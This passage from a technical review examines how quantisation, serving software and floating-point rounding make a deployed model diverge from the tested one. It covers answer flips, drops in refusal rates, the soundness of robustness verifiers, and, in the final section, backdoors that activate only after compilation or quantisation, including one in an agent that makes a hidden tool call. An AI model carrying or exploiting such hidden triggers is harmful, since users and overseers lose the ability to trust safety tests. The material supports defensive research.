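Both versions score 80%, so the quantised model meets any requirement on the overall score that the original met. But 100 answers have changed, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. If the answers that are now wrong include those about drug doses, a doctor who relied on the original's results for those questions no longer has evidence that the model answers them correctly.

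Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes *flips*. They applied six quantisation schemes to chat models, mainly Llama 2 and Yi, and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights, caused almost no flips. Flips were more common on harder tests. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 3–6% on an easier test of everyday physics.

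Dutta and colleagues found that models choose wrong answers by smaller margins than right ones, which helps explain why gains and losses in correct answers cancel. Without this difference, random errors would be expected to lower the score, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. When the largest Llama 2 model was right on MMLU, its chosen option led the next by 0.758 in probability on average, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit quantisation scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

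The changed wrong answers also became right more often than chance would suggest, presumably because the right option was often a close second. Counting changes from one wrong option to another would raise the MMLU total by 43%, so if as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, about 54% of the changed wrong answers became right.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation barely changed the accuracy of models that answer questions about images, but flipped 265 of 9,000 answers.

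### Separating damage from noise

Some answers flip even without compression. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions and compared them with a BF16 baseline.

| Version | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | +0.02 | 1.31% | No |
| Older GPU type | +0.14 | 2.73% | No |
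| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.71% | No |
| FP8 for attention and its stored data only | −0.79 | 9.03% | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.63% | Yes |

The two FP8 versions have almost the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. To tell them apart, Kübler and colleagues adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If quantisation does no net harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Suppose the model in the first example had 60 losses and 40 gains, so that its score fell from 80% to 78%. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least 60 losses in 100 flips would be about 2.8%, so this result is fairly strong evidence of a real drop. An analyst who treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference and dismiss the drop as noise.

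Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate alone is a poor test of degradation. This is right if only the overall score matters. A safety argument that relies on particular answers also needs the flip rate, because flips that cancel out in the score undermine it just as much as a net loss. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially on a small test set.

Large drops in score can come from the serving software rather than the rounding. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.70% in vLLM, while the original scored 57.15%. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, because the same file did much better in a spot check with another program.

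Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect of the serving program on unquantised models. They ran five models in FP16 on one type of GPU, using five serving programs and a reference implementation. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% in the reference implementation and 61.87% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. By default, Ollama penalised repeated tokens and inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token, tested separately, raised it by 7.35 points. Most of the gap therefore came from these defaults rather than from rounding. After Pape and colleagues aligned the settings, scores on some tests still differed by a few points.

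### Why long answers diverge

If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing the chosen token at each step, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no change, so the two versions diverge about 63% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, divergence is almost certain. In real models the rate varies, because rounding can only change a token where the top two scores are close.

Measured rates are often higher. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines speculative decoding, in which the server checks several proposed tokens in one step to save time. In BF16, checking four tokens at once changed 32% of answers within 64 tokens and 60% within 128. That is about 0.6% per token over the first 64 tokens and 0.8% over the next 64.

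The number format strongly affects whether outputs match. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size produced a different token by position 20 in 25% of cases in BF16, 3.6% in FP16 and none in FP32. Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this divergence, but they do not make a model give the same answers in two number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small Llama model repeated its answers exactly in BF16, but only 41% of them matched its FP16 answers.

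### Rounding and reasoning scores

Two different texts can give the same answer, so divergence does not always affect a score. Divergence matters more for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with seven or eight billion weights. Each model ran with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

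| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

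The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30. On the larger MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged between settings, yet its score varied by only about one point. Either most of the diverging answers reached the same result, or the gains and losses cancelled.

Averaging over more random samples reduces the variation in scores. The same model's BF16 score varied by 1.7 points across six settings with 16 samples per AIME problem, and by 0.4 points with 64. Computing in FP32 is more reliable but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before use. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

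### What four bits preserve

"4-bit" can describe many versions of a model. Recent NVIDIA chips support two 4-bit floating-point formats, in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor. According to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers, while MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors. MXFP4 therefore usually rounds more coarsely. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10% between the two formats and reduces it to under 1% with better scaling.

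In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) kept benchmark scores within normal sampling variation with as few as 3.3 bits per weight. They needed 5 to 6 bits to keep the probabilities of the next token almost unchanged.

Helcig and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities by taking the smaller value for each token and adding these up. If the original gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the quantised model gives them 0.5 each, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. They require an average overlap of at least 0.99. At 0.99, the models may still choose different tokens one time in 100. If those differences were spread evenly, a 100-token answer would match at most about 37% of the time.

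Studies of quantised reasoning models disagree, partly because they use different tests and model sizes. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that 4-bit weights can be lossless. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found modest losses on easy problems and frequent total failure on AIME, with small models affected most. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports results for a Qwen reasoning model that fit both accounts. With GPTQ, a common quantisation method, the model's AIME score stayed at 45.6% at 4 bits but fell to 30.0% at 3 bits. Its answers grew about 7% longer at 4 bits and 22% longer at 3 bits, which partly offsets the savings from quantisation. Its score on a science test rose from 50.0% to 58.1% at 4 bits, most likely by chance.

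*Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that 4-bit models mostly still wrote correct code. One quantisation method, QuIP#, did significantly worse on complex tasks, while another sometimes did better than the original model.

### Refusals after quantisation

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a quantised model still does so. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, audited 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine versions, a measure of text quality rose, or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

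Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Versions made for llama.cpp, a program popular on laptops, changed much less. In those using Q4_K_M, its main 4-bit format, or more bits, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.73 points, according to the model that judged the replies. The audit also tested truthfulness and social bias. Every correlation between a quality measure and a safety measure was positive in some models and negative in others.

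Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with three to four billion weights and found that two of them shifted, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's training) in BF16 and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on these prompts, but when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Human labels gave a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

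The 4-bit Llama model had not simply become safer. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks.

Both authors tested Llama-3.2-3B, with very different results.

| 4-bit version | Study | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Kadadekar | Plain harmful requests | Refuses 22.7 points less |
| GPTQ | Kadadekar | Plain harmful requests | Refuses 20.9 points less |
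| AWQ | Kaya | Jailbreaks | No significant change |
| GPTQ | Kaya | Jailbreaks | Complies 5.2 points less |
| Simple rounding | Kaya | Jailbreaks | Complies 10.3 points less |
| Q4_K_M | Kaya | Jailbreaks | No significant change |

The prompts explain some of this, but the last four rows share the same prompts. To find out why they differ, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors to the original weights. The average shift over six such versions of each model was close to zero. With its real rounding errors halved, Llama still complied 5.8 points less than the original model, although the probabilities it gave to ordinary text hardly changed. The shift therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors. That pattern varies with the format and, for GPTQ or AWQ, with the choice of sample text, so two audits of "the 4-bit model" may test different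 models.

The evidence for this explanation comes from small models and few random versions. For Llama, the three versions with shuffled rounding errors shifted on average about half as much as the version with the real errors, so the size of the errors may explain part of the effect.

The serving program can also affect a model's answers. Pape and colleagues found that the jailbreak success rate against one model varied by 8.9 points between programs running the same weights.

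### Better comparisons than accuracy

*Total variation* is one minus the overlap that Helcig and colleagues use, so it is 0.1 in the two-token example. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared it with the share of positions at which the most probable token changes. The original model and its altered copy read the same preceding text, so earlier differences could not build up. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. At a total variation of 0.02, about 2% of greedy token choices therefore change.

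Developers more often report the *KL divergence*, the average of log(p/q) under the original model, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and quantised models give a token. It is harder to interpret. Almeida Felicio found that the ratio of changed tokens to its square root varied fourfold between models and types of text. Software can also miscalculate it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) shows that a standard routine understated the average by 19% for one 8-bit model and gave impossible negative or infinite values for 30% of tokens.

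Neither measure shows whether the changes are harmful. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B. Across all 28, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (correlation −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. The divergence tracked how many answers flipped, but not whether they flipped to right or wrong.

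Developers have to repeat the safety tests on the version they serve to learn what happened to refusals. Kaya's design is a good one to follow. It gives both versions the same prompts and uses an 8-bit version to show how much change to expect from noise. In the test with forced openings, 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of replies without significantly moving the overall rate. The prompts should include harmless requests, so that a model that refuses everything does not pass as safe.

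If 10% of verdicts change, such a test needs about 3,800 prompts to measure the shift in the refusal rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

### Naming the version that was tested

Readers can apply a published safety result to a deployed model only if they know which version the developers tested. Research papers often omit this. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 whose authors ran language models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36% named the serving program. For papers with code on GitHub, about 63% of the repositories listed the software the code needed.

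Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model file and its number format, the serving program and its version, the hardware, the prompt template and the decoding settings. Developers could put the same details in a system card, the document in which they describe a model's safety tests. For a model that users reach only over the internet, Pape and colleagues suggest that the provider label each response with an identifier that changes whenever the serving system does. Evaluators could then tell whether their results still apply to the current system.

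Some models are originally released in low precision. Kübler and colleagues note that OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Safety tests on those weights don't have to allow for later quantisation unless someone converts the weights again.

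## Whether proofs about the source model hold for the deployed one

For networks small enough to analyse, engineers can prove properties that no test set could establish. A *robustness verifier* takes a network, an input x and a distance ε, and tries to prove that every input within ε of x gets the same class as x:

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

The distance may be the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 on the largest change lets every pixel move by up to 25 grey levels. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier finds either a proof or an x′ with a different class. An *incomplete* verifier is faster but leaves some cases unsettled because the ranges it computes are overestimates.

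Most of these tools prove results about the exact real-number function f, and those results may be false for the deployed program. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several other well-known verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output f(x; θ), even though the verifier calculates in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program may return.

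Theoretical soundness often comes from *interval arithmetic*. The verifier stores each number as a range and, after every step, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Take the earlier example of 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1 in FP32, whose exact sum is 2. Adding them in that order gives

2²⁴ + 1: between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2

then − 2²⁴: between 0 and 2

then + 1: between 1 and 3.

The final range contains the exact sum. But if the deployed program adds both ones before it subtracts 2²⁴, rounding drops each 1 in turn and the program returns 0, which is outside the range. The bounds are therefore theoretically sound but not practically sound for this program.

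The verifier could have avoided this by adding in the same order as the program, which gives a range from 0 to 4. Rounding to nearest always produces either the rounded-down or the rounded-up value, so the program's number stays inside the range at every step. The verifier must also use the program's number format. In double precision, every step of this sum is exact, so the range contains only the number 2 and excludes what an FP32 program returns in either order.

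Engineers can sometimes find out the order in which a program adds numbers. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check results from other people's hardware within a tolerance, mentions FPRev, a tool that reconstructs this order from measurements. Even the sum above gives a clue, because its result is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the order.

If the order of addition is unknown or can change, the bounds have to cover every possible order. There are 15 ways to add four numbers two at a time, about 34 million ways to add ten, and about 10³⁰ ways to add the 25 products in one output of LeNet-5's first convolution. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

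Using a bound that holds for any order takes less computation. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values. For the four numbers above, that is about 6, so all 15 orders must give a result between about −4 and 8. This range is three times as wide as the one for the program's actual order.

Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment, for instance on the order or precision of the additions. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Because the team designed the networks to mislead verifiers, the result does not show how often proofs about ordinary networks fail.

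### False proofs about trained networks

Earlier work had found false proofs about networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They verified both networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, and ran them in FP32 with five convolution methods.

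They started from an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image on which the winning class had the smallest lead. Finally, they changed small patches of that image at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the permitted distance, until rounding changed the class. The table shows how many of 32 images per data set led to a false proof.

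| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounts for 32 of the 82. Some searches failed only because the verifier ran out of time before it got close enough to a tie, so 82 is not an upper limit.

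Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. It happened to avoid these false proofs because it overestimates ranges, but a network built for the purpose could still cause it to produce one.

### How much margin a proof needs

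A safety margin for rounding error has to be in the network's outputs. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary, say 0.1, and claiming robustness only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing. If the winning class leads by only 10⁻⁹ throughout the larger region, its lead is just as small in the smaller one, and rounding can still reverse it.

Suppose that for every input in the region, the exact score of the winning class leads every other score by more than μ, and each of the deployed program's scores is within D of the exact one. By the margin rule, the deployed program keeps the same class if

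μ ≥ 2D.

An ordinary robustness proof only shows that the winning class's lead is above zero. To prove that the lead is above 2D, engineers can subtract 2D from that class's constant in the last layer and use the verifier to prove that the class still wins. Jia and Rinard used the same kind of adjustment to find their near-ties.

The margin must also cover the verifier's own rounding error. If the lead it computes may be too high by up to v, the condition becomes μ ≥ 2D + v. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that no existing complete verifier that used floating-point arithmetic offered any guarantee, so engineers using one had no reliable value for v.

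For example, suppose a sound verifier proves a lead of 0.001, and FP32 rounding can change each score by at most 0.00002. The proof still holds, because the required lead is only 0.00004. With BF16's coarser rounding, the comparable bound on the change in each score would be about 1.3, so the required lead would be about 2.6.

The bound D has to hold for every input in the region, not just for test samples, and has to account for every difference between f and the deployed program. For a quantised network, these differences include the quantisation error, which differential verification can sometimes bound. If a proof already covers the source model's rounded outputs, engineers can replace D with the tolerance e between the source and deployed models.

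### Certificates that include rounding

Murray developed a method that calculates the margin needed for rounding. It starts from a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the winning class's lead by at most L × d. If the lead at x is 0.5 and L is 2, the lead cannot fall below 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 anywhere within a distance ε = 0.2 of x.

This reasoning fails for a floating-point program, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore applies L only to the exact function and subtracts two rounding errors:

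computed lead at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact leads at x, and E₂ bounds that difference for every input within ε of x. In the example, E₁ + E₂ must be less than 0.1.

The method computes these limits layer by layer. Each layer may enlarge the error it receives and adds rounding errors of its own, which grow with the size of the numbers in the layer. The method also checks that no number can overflow, because an overflow would invalidate the error formulas.

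The error formula for each sum holds for any order of additions, so one certificate can cover processors that split their sums differently. The computed lead at x could even come from running the source model on a desktop computer, because E₁ connects that run to the exact function and E₂ connects the exact function to the deployed program. This is one of the few cases where a calculation on the source model directly supports a proof about the deployed one.

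The certificate assumes that the network consists of fully connected layers with activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU, and that the hardware rounds every operation to the nearest representable number. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators to future work. TensorFlow's FP32 mode breaks an assumption by replacing extremely small numbers with zero, but an extension of the theory covers this with larger error terms. Murray checked the main theory in Rocq, using one fixed order of additions, but did not check this extension or the Python program that issues the certificates.

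The table shows the share of test inputs certified as robust in FP32. The number of weights follows from the layer sizes. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Test set | Weights | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 million | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.4 million | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
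| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.7 million | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 million | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 2.3 million | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS | 4.2 million | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in FP64 and replaced some worst-case estimates with measurements. The method adds the FP64 run's own small error bound, so the result is still a proof.

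CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are much larger relative to the distance ε, so the possible rounding errors are larger relative to the change that the certificate has to allow. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

Each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after an initial calculation for each network that takes up to about three minutes. An older verifier, ERAN, also accounts for rounding but took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a GPU, even in a configuration that underestimated FP32 rounding. In its standard FP32 mode, ERAN verified 90.46% of the MNIST images and at most 0.02% of the images in each of the other four image sets.

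Accounting for rounding does not reduce the number of inputs that Murray's method certifies in FP64, but in FP16 the method certifies none. Its error bounds become useless when n × u reaches 1, where n is the number of input values and u is the unit roundoff. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 input values, so n × u is 1.5 in FP16. Many accelerators keep running totals in FP32, and a theory that modelled this might give useful certificates.

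Murray also searched for false certificates from an earlier certifier that ignores rounding in the network. For three ordinarily trained FP32 networks, the search found them only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, it found no certified test image with a nearby image that the network classified differently. The search could have missed some, but the results suggest that rounding rarely invalidates such a certificate for an ordinary FP32 network. The certifier cannot detect the exceptions, though. When Murray added to the MNIST network large constants that would cancel out in exact arithmetic, at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images had false certificates, while accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points.

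### Verifying the C code

Engineers can also verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Software verifiers analyse C code, including the rounding of each operation, and try to prove that the code always satisfies a stated property. Such a proof needs no separate allowance for rounding, but it assumes that the maths library matches the verifier's model of it and that the compiler preserves the C code's arithmetic, as CompCert does.

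Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show why this can matter even for a single activation function. SoftSign is

x / (|x| + 1),

which never decreases as x increases over the real numbers. In FP32, however, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x ≈ 15.00000286. The input has risen by 0.00000286, but FP32 numbers are further apart above 16, so the sum |x| + 1 rounds up and rises by 0.00000381. The denominator therefore grows too much and the quotient falls. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by evaluating it only at the two ends of a range could miss such a value.

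Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs to measure how well software verifiers handle neural networks. The programs range from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each comes with a property to check, and where possible they established the correct verdict in advance. They ran eight verifiers and allowed each 15 minutes of processor time per program.

On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. They did best on single layers with 2 to 10 values, with 42% correct. Correct answers averaged below 10% for small networks designed for the benchmark and 3% for networks that control simulated vehicles and similar systems.

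CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. All 121 were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but do not create false confidence. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but solved only six of 96 problems about networks that approximate a curve.

Many wrong answers involved functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers on the affected programs almost disappeared. The tools have not improved steadily from version to version. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

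The benchmark also gives some evidence about how well real-number results carry over to code. Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C and reproduced 206 of 208 violations that real-number verifiers had found. They could not check the proofs of safety in the same way, because running a program on a single input can confirm a violation but not a proof.

### Integer programming and fixed-point networks

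Mixed-integer verifiers can account for rounding too. Jia and Rinard considered a solver that uses exact fractions, which would remove the verifier's own errors. Its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it. A more practical solver would round all its bounds outwards and add an allowance for the network's rounding. Its proofs would hold only for the stated implementation, so switching to Winograd's method or BF16 could invalidate them.

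FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool, handles floating-point networks in a mixed-integer program by using ranges of real numbers. According to Murray, its developers tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still see a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their implementations. They propose closing it with continuous constraint programming, which searches over ranges of real numbers.

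Another option is to design the network so that small rounding errors disappear. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting each layer's inputs and weights to evenly spaced values. If the inputs are multiples of 1/16 and the weights are multiples of 1/64, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. If an implementation's error is always below 0.0004, rounding its result to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact sum. Implementations that add in different orders then agree, and a proof about the exact sums applies to all of them.

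Fixed-point networks use integers from the start. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes the exact bit-level behaviour of such a network as a mixed-integer linear program. The method is intended for safety-critical systems whose processors support only integer arithmetic. It took about a tenth of the time of earlier bit-level solvers on the problems that both solved.

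Such a proof needs no margin for rounding, but the program must handle overflow and rescaling exactly as the encoding does. For example, if the target processor rounds ties differently, engineers have to correct the encoding and run the verifier again.

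## Differences planted by an attacker, and checks on which model is running

Szász and colleagues built networks that mislead verifiers, showing that someone can deliberately tie a network's behaviour to its deployment environment. Error budgets and sampling limits assume that the source and deployed models differ by accident, and that most differences are therefore small and scattered. An attacker who controls the weights can make the difference large and confine it to inputs that contain a chosen pattern, or *trigger*. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a *backdoor*.

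Suppose the trigger is one particular patch of 8 by 8 colour pixels. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256¹⁹², or about 10⁴⁶², possible patches, so a random test image will practically never contain the trigger. If the source and deployed models agree on 3,000 ordinary images, the 3/n rule still puts an upper limit of about 0.1% on how often they disagree on such images. But the attacker decides when the trigger appears, so this limit can't be used to estimate how often the deployed model will fail.

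### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Chen and colleagues had found no changed classes when they compiled ordinary classifiers. They then built networks that pass the same test but contain a backdoor. They used six image classifiers and official versions of PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger sent images to the attacker's chosen class about as often as chance. After compilation, it succeeded on 96.6% to 100% of images, depending on the classifier, compiler and hardware. On images without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors flagged nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

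One network's backdoor worked in only one of the six combinations of compiler and processor, PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, where the trigger succeeded on 99.79% of images. In the other five, it succeeded on about 10.8%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Engineers who tested the compiled model on a CPU would have missed the backdoor even if they had known the trigger.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven language models with one to eight billion weights. The backdoors work only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase and the model is run with an optimisation. The average success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler, 95.4% with INT8 quantisation and 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which records a series of GPU commands and replays them. Backdoors made for PyTorch's compiler still worked 55.3% of the time in vLLM.

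These averages probably overstate the effect of the attack. Every task had only two possible answers, and some unaltered models already gave the attacker's answer to most triggered prompts. The backdoors were also not fully hidden. In the 14 settings that Wang and colleagues report in detail, the unoptimised models failed to give the harmless answer to about one triggered prompt in ten.

A change of GPU can be enough to trigger a planted difference. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered three image classifiers so that one chosen image would get different classes on two NVIDIA GPUs. They succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs and every classifier, with one exception described below. This attack is narrower than one with a trigger that works on any image. When they tried to target more than four images in one model, the success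 rate fell below 50%.

### Unintended triggers in public models

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched for images on which the top two scores nearly tied and compilation changed the predicted class. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values, as long as compilation still changed the class at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels formed the trigger, and they found a trigger for 31 of the 100 models.

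The margin rule predicts such cases. The triggers were large, and in one example the search could change 25,373 pixels, which would be about half of a typical 224-by-224 image. A camera is very unlikely to produce such an image by chance. The result disproves decision equivalence over the whole domain for these 31 models, but it is weak evidence of danger in ordinary use.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

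Quantisation gives an attacker more opportunity than compilation does, because many different source networks round to the same quantised network. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that these source networks can behave differently. A harmful quantised model can therefore have a source model that passes every test.

Researchers first showed this with image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports backdoors that worked on 9% to 29% of images in floating point and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to do it with language models. They altered five models and tested the 8-bit format LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked nine of the GGUF formats used by llama.cpp and Ollama.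 The table gives examples from these studies and from Dardini and colleagues.

| Source | Year | Model and format | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | 2024 | StarCoder-3b, LLM.int8() | Writes code without detected vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M | Writes code without detected vulnerabilities | 99.9% | 20.0% |
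| Egashira and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M | Mentions a chosen brand | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Egashira and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B, Q4_K_M | Complies with jailbreak prompts | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| Dardini and colleagues | 2026 | M2M100 (translation), NF4 | Swaps "friend" and "enemy" | 0% | 85.0% |

At full precision, the altered source model can look more secure than the original. The unaltered StarCoder-3b wrote secure code only 70.5% of the time, so a user comparing the two would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

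The choice of format can matter more than the number of bits. Dardini and colleagues prepared a second translation model, NLLB, to swap terms in INT8, where it swapped 84% of them. It swapped 46% in NF4 but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. A clean test in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe in another. The attack did leave a trace in the source models, lowering their translation scores by 5 to 6 points out of 100. The test messages were artificial, so the rates may differ for real ones.

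*AGENTQ* (2026) describes a similar attack on an agent, a language model that can call other software. In one test, the agent made a hidden extra call in all 10 NF4 runs and in no FP16 runs, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

### What the defences cover

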